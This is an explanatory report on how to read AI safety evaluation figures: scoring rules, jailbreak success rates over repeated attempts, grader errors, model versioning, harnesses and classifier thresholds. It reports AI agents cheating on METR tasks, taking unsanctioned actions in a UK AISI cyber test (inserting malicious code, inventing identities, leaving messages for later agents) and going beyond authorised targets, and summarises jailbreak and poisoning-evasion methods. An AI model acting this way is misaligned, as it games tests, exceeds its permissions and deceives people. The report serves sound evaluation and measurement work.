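A separate alarm in the same simulation shows why the benign class needs a definition. The alarm went off for 29 of 45 batches of data that contained no fault, a false-positive rate of 64% if every fault-free batch counts as benign. By level of demand, the counts were 15 of 15, 0 of 15 and 14 of 15. The alarm was meant to detect that conditions had changed since the researchers set it up, and only the middle level matched those original conditions. If only the batches at that level count as benign, the 29 alarms were correct and the false-positive rate was 0 of 15.

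### Rules that decide what counts as a success

Testers also have to decide how to score answers that break the rules of the test. METR (2026) faced this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

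METR's standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard the six attempts (two out of four) and 80% if cheating counts as success. These ten tasks therefore lie beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second and well within it under the third.

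Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the set are 16 hours or longer. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

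Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when measuring what the model can do within the rules. A company that wants to know whether its agents will break rules to finish a job needs a separate count of cheating attempts. Both figures depend on detection, since any cheating that METR missed would count as an honest success. METR published all three estimates, so readers can at least see how much the scoring rule affected the result.

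Less obvious rules can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues automatically counted an empty response as a refusal, because some providers' filters return nothing when they block a request. The rule makes sense for blocked requests, but it would also score a crash as safe behaviour. A report should give the number of empty responses so that readers can check how much they affect the refusal rate.

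### Actions and runs

The counts also depend on what is treated as a case, which can be a single attempt, a prompt with all its attempts, a conversation, a complete agent run or one event within a run. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test in which agents had open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. Some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it.

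AISI ran its test 122 times on seven models and catalogued 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. The share of runs with at least one action is 10 of 122, or 8.2%. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 0.16 actions per run, but this is not a 16% chance that a run goes wrong, since one run can contain several actions. The pooled 8.2% also conceals a large difference between models:

| Model | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one | All runs | Share of runs |
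|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 17 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2 | 1 | 35 | 3% |
| Five other models | 0 | 0 | 44 | 0% |

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained line of activity. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. The 21% therefore applies only to those 43 runs, and AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

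### Success in at least one of several attempts

Tests of jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained a harmful answer. It depends heavily on how many attempts the testers allow. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So:

Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

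*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The increase comes entirely from the extra attempts.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that attempts are independent. Both assumptions often fail. The invented classifier was tested on 400 harmful requests, made up of ten wordings of each of 40 templates, and let through 28 of them (7%). For an attacker who tries all ten wordings, the formula predicts at least one success on 52% of templates (1 − 0.93¹⁰). But the attacker would succeed on only 3 of the 40 templates (7.5%) if all the misses came from three templates, and on 28 (70%) if each miss came from a different one. All three results are compatible with the published detection rate of 93%.

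*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) relaxes the assumption of a fixed p by using a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of success vary across prompts. Suppose the average chance is still 1% per attempt, but it is close to zero for most prompts and much higher for a few (a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9). At least one of ninety attempts would then succeed on about 21% of prompts, compared with 60% if p were fixed at 1%.

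Measuring the cumulative rate is better than calculating it. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2, a small and fairly old model. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, half of the requests produced at least one response that a language-model grader counted as harmful. One author, reading the responses informally, estimated 42%. The team did not validate the grader or repeat the experiment, and they leave open whether some of the extra successes were incoherent text that the grader wrongly counted. Still, the gap is large enough that a single refusal is weak evidence of how a model behaves under repeated requests.

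The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting the rate per attempt, the cumulative rate, any controls for near-duplicate attempts, and what the testers did when an attack succeeded early. Early stopping distorts the rate per attempt. Suppose testers allow ten attempts on each of two prompts but stop at the first success. If one prompt always succeeds and the other never does, they record one success in 11 attempts, or 9%, although the average chance of success across the two prompts is 50%.

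### Comparing attack success rates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support their conclusions. A comparison is fair only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and do so accurately.

Their main example of different quantities is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an existing attack. Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request with their own method and kept the one that a scoring model ranked most harmful, but they generated only one response with the existing attack. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed 98% of the time with 392 responses, so the 58-point gap is little evidence of which method is better.

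Simply repeating a request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, in which Llama 2 had complied with 31% of the unmodified requests when asked once. They sent each unmodified request 50 times, with a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and the model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues still conclude that researchers should compare any new attack with plain repetition over the same number of attempts.

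The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% of them with up to 25 responses per request, while an attack that uses a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with a single response. When both were allowed up to five responses per request, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% and the fictional scenario on 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could make, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

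Mislabeling requests as harmful can also make measurements inaccurate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from the set of 160 that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that the rules plainly allowed. When benign requests are labeled harmful, helpful answers to them count as safety failures.

The grader makes errors too. If it sometimes misses harmful answers and sometimes flags harmless ones, then on average:

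Measured rate = true rate × grader's detection rate + (1 − true rate) × grader's false-positive rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, with a grader that is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the grader detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The grader's accuracy also pools two kinds of error, so a report should give its detection rate and false-positive rate separately for each system tested.

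Real differences between graders can be much larger. Nguyen and colleagues graded attacks that translate harmful requests into less widely spoken languages, using 50 requests on each of three small models. A check for the absence of refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 attempts as successes, or 96%. A language model that followed detailed scoring instructions counted four, or 2.7%. The researchers read 50 responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

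Readers can rarely correct such comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough. If a developer publishes the number of attempts on each prompt and the grader's verdict on every attempt, readers can calculate the success rate for one, five or 50 attempts.

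## The version and configuration of the system tested

Every count in a safety report applies to one system on one date. The invented classifier blocked 372 of 400 harmful requests, but a customer who buys it a year later under the same product name may get different software. A snapshot is one unchanging version of a model or classifier, and its configuration is everything around it that affects its behaviour. A report has to state both the snapshot and the configuration, because readers can't work them out from the results.

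### What identifies a tested system

The table lists ten fields, each with its entry for the invented test and the mistake a reader is likely to make if a report omits it. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's first message. The harness is the software that presents the tasks, provides any tools and manages what the model remembers. Numerical precision is the number of bits that store each of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

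| Field | Entry for the invented test | Likely mistake if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot identifier | Build 1.4.2, with a hash of the file | Applying the result to whatever the product name stands for today |
| Test date | 14 April 2026 | Assuming that later safeguards were already running |
| System prompt | None | Crediting the model with refusals that its instructions caused |
| Active safeguards and their versions | This classifier alone | Taking the work of several layers for the work of one |
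| Tools and internet access | None | Taking what the model looked up for what it knows |
| Reasoning setting | Does not apply | Expecting the cheapest setting to match the most expensive |
| Sampling settings | Does not apply; same score every time | Taking the best of several answers for a typical one |
| Harness | Script that sends each request once, as one message | Taking a limit of the software for a limit of the model |
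| Numerical precision | 16-bit | Expecting a compressed copy to behave identically |
| Grader's version and prompt | None; the script records each block | Taking a change of grader for a change in the system |

A classifier leaves several rows nearly empty, but a language model needs all ten.

McCaslin and colleagues give a precise example of the first entry for an imaginary model called Apex 2.7. It lists a near-final version without safeguards and a final version with them, gives each a timestamp to the second, and confirms that the final version is identical to the public release. Under STREAM, testers who ran only an earlier version should estimate how far its capabilities differ from those of the released model.

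A model's everyday name does not reliably identify it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published benchmark results and describe how one model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places. They also looked for settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), the maximum answer length and the prompt template. At least one field they consider necessary for reproducing a result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Most of these are ordinary capability benchmarks, so the figure is weak evidence about safety reports in particular.

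A report should give the test date as well as the snapshot identifier, because the software around a model can change while the identifier stays the same. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that a model's weights stay fixed for as long as its identifier exists. But the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and Anthropic warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. If a developer doesn't publish version numbers for its classifiers, the date is the best clue to which ones were running.

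Precision matters because companies that host models can store the weights in fewer bits to save memory, which slightly alters the model's calculations. In the invented test, a request that scored 0.801 with 16-bit weights might score 0.798 with 4-bit weights, fall below the 0.80 threshold and get through. Few requests score that close to the threshold, so the detection rate would probably change little.

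The report should describe the grader, even though it is not part of the product. In the translation test by Nguyen and colleagues, two graders gave almost opposite results. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the grader's base model, any changes to it, an example of its prompt, and how the testers combined repeated gradings. They cite evidence that automated graders can recognise answers from their own model family and score them more favourably. If a developer switched to a grader from the tested model's family between two reports, the score could therefore improve even though the tested model had not changed.

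### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. An AI agent gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. The agent's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline.

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. According to its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations (compaction). Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9%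 with the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but the reasoning setting also differed, at "max" for the first and "high" for the second. When the reasoning setting was the same, changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 81 points. Scores varied by 45 points across reasoning settings with the Standard harness, but by only three with the Provider Adapter. More reasoning did not always help, since Astra did better with none than with a little when it used the Standard harness.

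OpenAI had described the likely mechanism in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's staff examined the attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

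Many readers who didn't know about the harnesses wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own launch coverage did the same. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, an eightfold improvement rather than a thirteenfold one.

ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and its Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with its own developer's features. Provider Adapter results are usually more relevant to a report on a dangerous capability, because a malicious customer can switch on the same features. A developer that ruled out such a capability after testing only without those features could be badly wrong. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two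 kinds of result.

With a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run its own code, and it wrote small programs for individual games, including a maze solver. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter, so a reader who didn't know Astra had one would misjudge the comparison.

### When the tested system is not the released one

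Developers often have to test a model before it is finished, so the released model may differ from the one in the report. McCaslin and colleagues warn that earlier versions are often less capable, so the report understates the risk. The tested version can also be more capable than the released one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on an older set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computing power. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, The Decoder reported scores of 41% at the low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, which could also process images. ARC Prize added a notice to its original post, but anyone who had saved the earlier numbers would have expected too much of the product.

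A second o3 result shows why both the test set and the system need version numbers. OpenAI claimed in December 2024 that o3 solved more than 25% of FrontierMath's problems, but Epoch AI measured about 10% in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that the first figure came from a prerelease model and that the set of problems had also changed. Nobody can tell from the two percentages how much of the gap each change explains.

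A developer may also test several snapshots and publish the highest score. In *Silent Updates*, an August 2026 preprint about what AI companies disclose after release, Abraham and Bucknall found an example in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic stated that it had evaluated the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures were maximums across several internal snapshots, including variants with safeguards removed.

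Taking the maximum is cautious for a dangerous capability because it is more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it. For a safeguard, it is more likely to understate the danger. Suppose a developer tested three builds of the invented classifier, which blocked 352, 372 and 360 of the 400 harmful requests, and released the third. The best score would be 93%, but customers would get the build that scored 90%. Choosing the best score also favours lucky results. If five builds all had a true detection rate of 93% and the developer tested each on a fresh sample of 400 requests, the best score would be about 1.5 points too high on average.

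Finally, the same model can behave differently depending on where people use it. A chatbot has its own system prompt and safeguards, while companies that build on the model send requests from their software through an application programming interface (API). Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that offer both, and none disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was running. A regulator who tests the chatbot therefore can't assume that the result applies to the API. For example, according to OpenAI's July post, ChatGPT retains reasoning and uses compaction, but software built on OpenAI's older interface may not.

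Other companies that host a model can also configure it differently. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's API does not have. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of each model.

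### Tests with safeguards on and off

Whether a test should include the safeguards depends on what the developer wants to claim. Suppose the language model behind the invented classifier would answer 240 of the 400 harmful requests if nothing filtered them. With the classifier running, only the 28 requests it lets through could get an answer, so:

- Harmful answers without the classifier = 240 ÷ 400 = 60%
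- Harmful answers with the classifier = at most 28 ÷ 400 = 7%

The 60% measures what the model would do if an attacker got past the classifier. A test without the classifier could not have produced the 7%, which measures how well the whole product handles these particular requests.

Testing without safeguards is the right choice for finding out whether a model has a dangerous capability. In such a test, a refusal looks like an inability to answer, although a jailbreak might later elicit the answer. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of "unlearning", which trains dangerous knowledge out of a model. The knowledge could appear to be gone in a test when a determined attacker could still recover it. The case for removing safeguards is even stronger when people can download the weights, because they can run the model without the developer's filters.

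Testing with filters off is the wrong choice when the developer wants to claim that its product protects people, or to estimate how often it refuses legitimate requests, because those results depend on the filters customers will encounter. UK AISI's July cyber test, for example, ran with the developers' misuse filters off, so it cannot show how often those filters would have stopped the agents.

Removing safeguards can also distort a measurement of capability, because developers sometimes do it by training the model further, which can make it worse at the task. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them. They recommend testing both versions. An evaluation report should also state how many questions the model refused and how hard the testers tried to get around its safeguards.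 The sample answer from McCaslin and colleagues lists, among other methods, 47 jailbreak techniques that a team developed over 240 working hours.

A report that compares two models must give the version and configuration of both. When OpenAI announced Astra, it described a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and Astra did so in 0%. It is unclear from this sentence whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If Astra ran with them, they may account for some of the improvement, but otherwise the improvement lies in the model.

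### What outsiders can verify

Even a complete list of settings describes only the system the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can connect that system to the one customers use. They define a silent update as a change in a deployed system's behaviour that the company does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

The researchers scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They used only public documents, terms of service and what an ordinary customer can see through the API. One researcher did all the scoring and linked each score to a passage or an API response. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores and whether similar evidence had led to similar scores, but did not score the companies independently. When no company met a criterion, the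 researchers searched again for one that did.

| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot in its safety evaluation | 1 (partially) |
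| Lets an outsider verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

The one partial success is Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7. Most of these companies publish a good deal of safety testing, so the pattern doesn't suggest that they skip it.

The zero in the last row reflects only public evidence, so a company could have an excellent internal record of which system it tested and still score zero. The scores depend on one person's reading of the criteria, and Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that they have not measured whether a second scorer would agree. This uncertainty matters more for borderline items, such as Anthropic's partial credit, than for the last row, where a single counterexample would have changed the result.

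Their main worked example is OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the best-documented models in the sample. Suppose an auditor wants to check one of the safety scores in its 40-page system card:

1. The card gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Both are names for a family of systems that can change over time.
2. The API offers dated snapshots, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't say which snapshot produced the scores.
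3. The auditor could guess that it was the first one and may well be right. Even so, the identifier in the API's reply is only OpenAI's own statement. Nothing public proves that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it are the ones OpenAI tested.
4. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, so the auditor can't tell which revision of them was in force for the tested system.
5. The auditor could run a similar test and compare the results, but OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its service for competing products, and a cautious auditor might read that as covering benchmarks.

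OpenAI could have avoided the second problem by printing the dated identifier next to each score.

### What would close the gap

Fixed identifiers are the easiest way to show which version was tested. DeepSeek's identifier "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it changed through ten documented releases, so a result published under that name could have come from any of them. Anthropic's fixed identifiers avoid this problem, but for some earlier models Anthropic also accepts aliases, shorter names that point to the most recent snapshot.

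Aliases are convenient and do little harm if the company publishes what they point to. Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes a request that customers can send to find the full identifier behind an alias. Testers who use an alias should look up the full identifier on the day of the test and report it, because the alias may later point to a different version.

A content hash can identify a model's files as strictly as it identifies a test set. Abraham and Bucknall found the strongest example at Replicate, a company that hosts other people's models. Its customers can call a version by its hash, and old versions remain available. According to Replicate's *Model versions*, retraining a model, fixing a bug in its code and updating the software it depends on all result in a new version. But Replicate also runs more than 100 "official models", including a version of Meta's Llama 3. Customers call these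 without a version number, and the company keeps them up to date.

Abraham and Bucknall show that fixed, hashed versions are technically practical. They also conclude that an evaluator who records a version's hash can later verify that the served files are identical to the tested ones. That seems slightly too strong, because a customer who can see only the hash that the host reports still has to trust the host to run the matching files.

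A hash of the weights alone would prove even less. Two services could run the same language model, one with the invented classifier switched on and one with it switched off. The first would block 372 of the 400 harmful requests and the second none, yet the hash would be the same for both. The hash would also stay the same if the developer changed the system prompt or a sampling setting, or added a router that sends some requests to a cheaper model. To cover these changes, the developer would have to hash a complete record of the configuration, including the text of the prompts and the version of every classifier, and issue a new hash whenever any of it changed.

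Outside testing can catch some changes that hashes miss, because it measures the behaviour of the whole system. The invented classifier's scores don't vary between runs, so if an outsider reran the 400 harmful requests and even one verdict differed, something in the system or the harness must have changed. A language model's answers do vary. For model B in the earlier example, which had a 90% chance of refusing each of 100 prompts, two tests with five runs per prompt could easily differ by up to 3.7 percentage points without any change in the model:

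1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500) = 3.7 percentage points

A smaller difference would therefore be weak evidence that the system has changed. Even a perfect match shows only that the system behaves as before on those prompts, and it could still have changed in other ways.

Such tests require permission as well as access. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms, either explicitly or through broader clauses about competing products. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for disclosure in the study, prohibits using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause about competing products, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among its concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose which changes should require disclosure or a new evaluation, and they also recommend legal protection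 for outsiders who test these systems in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Companies have a legitimate reason to stop rivals from copying their models, so the protection would probably need conditions. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that testers could be required to publish their methods, show that their purpose is non-commercial and notify the company.

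## The threshold at which the system was judged

The threshold turns the invented classifier's scores into decisions. A developer can move it without changing the classifier's file, so a build with the same hash can let through twice as many harmful requests as it did the day before. The table gives the results for the 2,000 test requests at three thresholds, using the same scores each time.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Benign requests blocked | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
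|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 388 of 400 | 64 of 1,600 | 97% | 4% | 96.2% |
| 0.80 | 372 of 400 | 12 of 1,600 | 93% | 0.75% | 98% |
| 0.90 | 340 of 400 | 3 of 1,600 | 85% | 0.19% | 96.9% |

Each row is an operating point. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 blocks 16 more harmful requests but also 52 more benign ones. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 blocks nine fewer benign requests but lets through 32 more harmful ones. Accuracy is highest at 0.80, but that is a poor reason to choose that threshold, because accuracy gives equal weight to a missed request for a nerve agent and a blocked question about drain cleaner.

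The detection rate and the false-positive rate have to come from the same row. A developer that advertised 97% detection and a 0.19% false-positive rate would be combining results that the classifier doesn't achieve at any single threshold.

### Why the area under the ROC curve is not enough

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The invented classifier's curve starts at 0% on both axes, where the threshold is so high that the classifier blocks nothing. It passes through the three operating points in the table and ends at 100% on both axes, where the classifier blocks everything.

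The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) summarizes the whole curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Joining the invented classifier's known points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.98.

About 96% of the area under the ROC curve (AUC) lies to the right of the 4% false-positive rate, at thresholds that few developers would use. The AUC also doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. If an update halved every score, the requests would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change. But no request could then score above 0.50, so at a threshold of 0.80 the classifier would block nothing.

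Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, measured a failure much like this one in filters for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and passes them to a language model to answer from. An attacker can plant false documents in the collection, and the filter is supposed to remove them. The researchers trained a filter that caught every planted document in a medical collection, where the planted documents differed in length from the genuine ones. When they padded the planted documents to a normal length with shuffled words that added no meaning, the filter's AUC was still 0.953, but at its usual threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted documents.

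When the researchers moved the threshold so that the filter wrongly removed 5% of genuine documents, its miss rate was 32.1%. The scores still contained useful information, and a better threshold recovered much of it. Many attacks begin each planted document with the exact question it is meant to answer falsely. Deleting that question cut the AUC of RAGuard, a published filter that the researchers re-implemented, from 0.953 to 0.758 and raised its miss rate from 19.1% to 76.3%. A new threshold could help RAGuard less because its ranking of documents had deteriorated.

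Kumar and Sahaym also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against planted documents, and 12 omitted the false-positive rate at the threshold in use. Judging by their table, the 12 seem to include one defence that is not a detector and another for which only a target rate is given. Only one of the 21 reported any measure of ranking, so omitting the false-positive rate is a more common problem here than relying on the AUC. The survey covers one narrow type of safeguard, and the proportion could be quite different for others.

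### A published rate of 50% that was really 1.5%

A report can give a false-positive rate for the right threshold and still get the number wrong. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, recalculated the published results for DonkeyRail, a program meant to stop malicious instructions that copy themselves from one AI agent to the next. It flags an agent's reply if it closely resembles text the agent has retrieved. For a version that used a single measure of word overlap, the published false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.500036, or about half of benign cases. Xiao counted the benign cases that scored 0.5 or higher and found 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%.

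The error came from interpolation. This version makes a single yes-or-no split, so it can give only two scores, and 0.5 falls between them. With the threshold at the higher score, the false-positive rate is 1.5%. At the lower score it is 100%, because every case scores at least that much. The software drew a straight line between these two points and read off a value near the middle, but no threshold produces that rate, because the false-positive rate changes only when the threshold passes a score.

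A reader who knew the denominator could have spotted the mistake. Multiplying 0.500036 by 1,500 gives 750.05 cases, but the number of flagged cases must be a whole number.

All 21 published configurations of DonkeyRail had the same fault. Direct counting changed the false-positive rate in 19 of them, and at least one of the two rates in all 21. Some changes were small. For example, in a version that combines three measures of overlap, the false-positive rate fell from 2.2% to 1.9%, while the AUC stayed at 0.998 because it doesn't depend on any particular threshold.

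### Precision and the base rate

Precision, the share of blocked requests that are really harmful, depends on the operating point and on the base rate, which is the share of harmful requests in real use. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then harmful requests that the classifier blocks make up b × d of all traffic, and benign requests that it blocks make up (1 − b) × f. So:

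Precision = b × d ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

At the 0.80 threshold, with the test's mix of one harmful request in five:

0.2 × 0.93 ÷ (0.2 × 0.93 + 0.8 × 0.0075) = 0.186 ÷ 0.192 = 96.9%

If only one request in 1,000 is harmful:

0.001 × 0.93 ÷ (0.001 × 0.93 + 0.999 × 0.0075) = 0.00093 ÷ 0.00842 = 11.0%

The classifier's two error rates have not changed, but about eight of every nine blocked requests are now benign. The next table repeats the calculation for all three thresholds and adds the number of requests blocked per million.

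| Threshold | Precision on the test mix | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | Harmful requests blocked, of 1,000 | Benign requests blocked, of 999,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 85.8% | 2.4% | 970 | 39,960 |
| 0.80 | 96.9% | 11.0% | 930 | 7,493 |
| 0.90 | 99.1% | 31.2% | 850 | 1,873 |

In the test, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 wrongly blocked about three more requests for each extra harmful request caught. In real use at this base rate, it would wrongly block about 800 more for each one caught.

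The base rate is often a guess, and the false-positive rate in deployment may differ from the rate in the test. If the false-positive rate were the one measured on ordinary traffic alone (2 of 1,200), the classifier's precision would be about 36% instead of 11%.

How much low precision matters depends on what happens to flagged requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage Anthropic system. A first classifier, which uses very little computation, sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate one, and the system refuses only 0.05% of queries. Over 99% of the first classifier's flags therefore do not lead to a refusal, but each uses only a little computing time. Responses stronger than a second check need better evidence. OpenAI's developer documentation, for instance, describes action against organisations whose suspicious cybersecurity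 traffic exceeds a defined threshold, which involves judging a customer's activity as well as single requests.

The F1 score, a common summary of a classifier's performance, also depends on the base rate. It is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

At a threshold of 0.80, the invented classifier has an F1 of 94.9% on the test mix, but 19.7% if one request in 1,000 is harmful. The F1 score also doesn't show the balance between missed harmful messages and false alarms. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety classifiers, gives the larger one an F1 of 82.9% on one set of test messages. A classifier could get that score by catching 98% of harmful messages with a precision of 72%, or by catching 72% with a precision of 98%. A developer worried about weapons would accept only the first.

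### How the developer chose the threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to decide how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose a missed harmful request does ρ times as much damage as a wrongly blocked benign one. If a request has a probability p of being harmful, letting it through does p × ρ of damage on average, and blocking it does 1 − p. Blocking is the better choice when p × ρ is at least 1 − p, which gives:

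Threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + ρ)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the developer should block anything with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. A threshold of 0.80 would be right only if a wrongful block were four times as bad as a miss, which would be a strange view for a developer guarding against chemical weapons.

The rule works only if the scores are true probabilities, and a score that is accurate in the test can be badly wrong in use. In the invented test, 16 (24%) of the 68 requests that scored between 0.60 and 0.80 were harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful in use, only about 0.12% of the requests in that range would be harmful.

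Kumar and Sahaym used this rule for their own filter and found no other defence in their survey with a threshold tied to the harm a mistake would do. They also found that the rule changed no decisions in 12 of the 26 test conditions they examined. When a test is so easy that nearly every harmful case scores close to 1 and nearly every benign case close to 0, any threshold in between gives the same result, so the test can't help anyone choose one.

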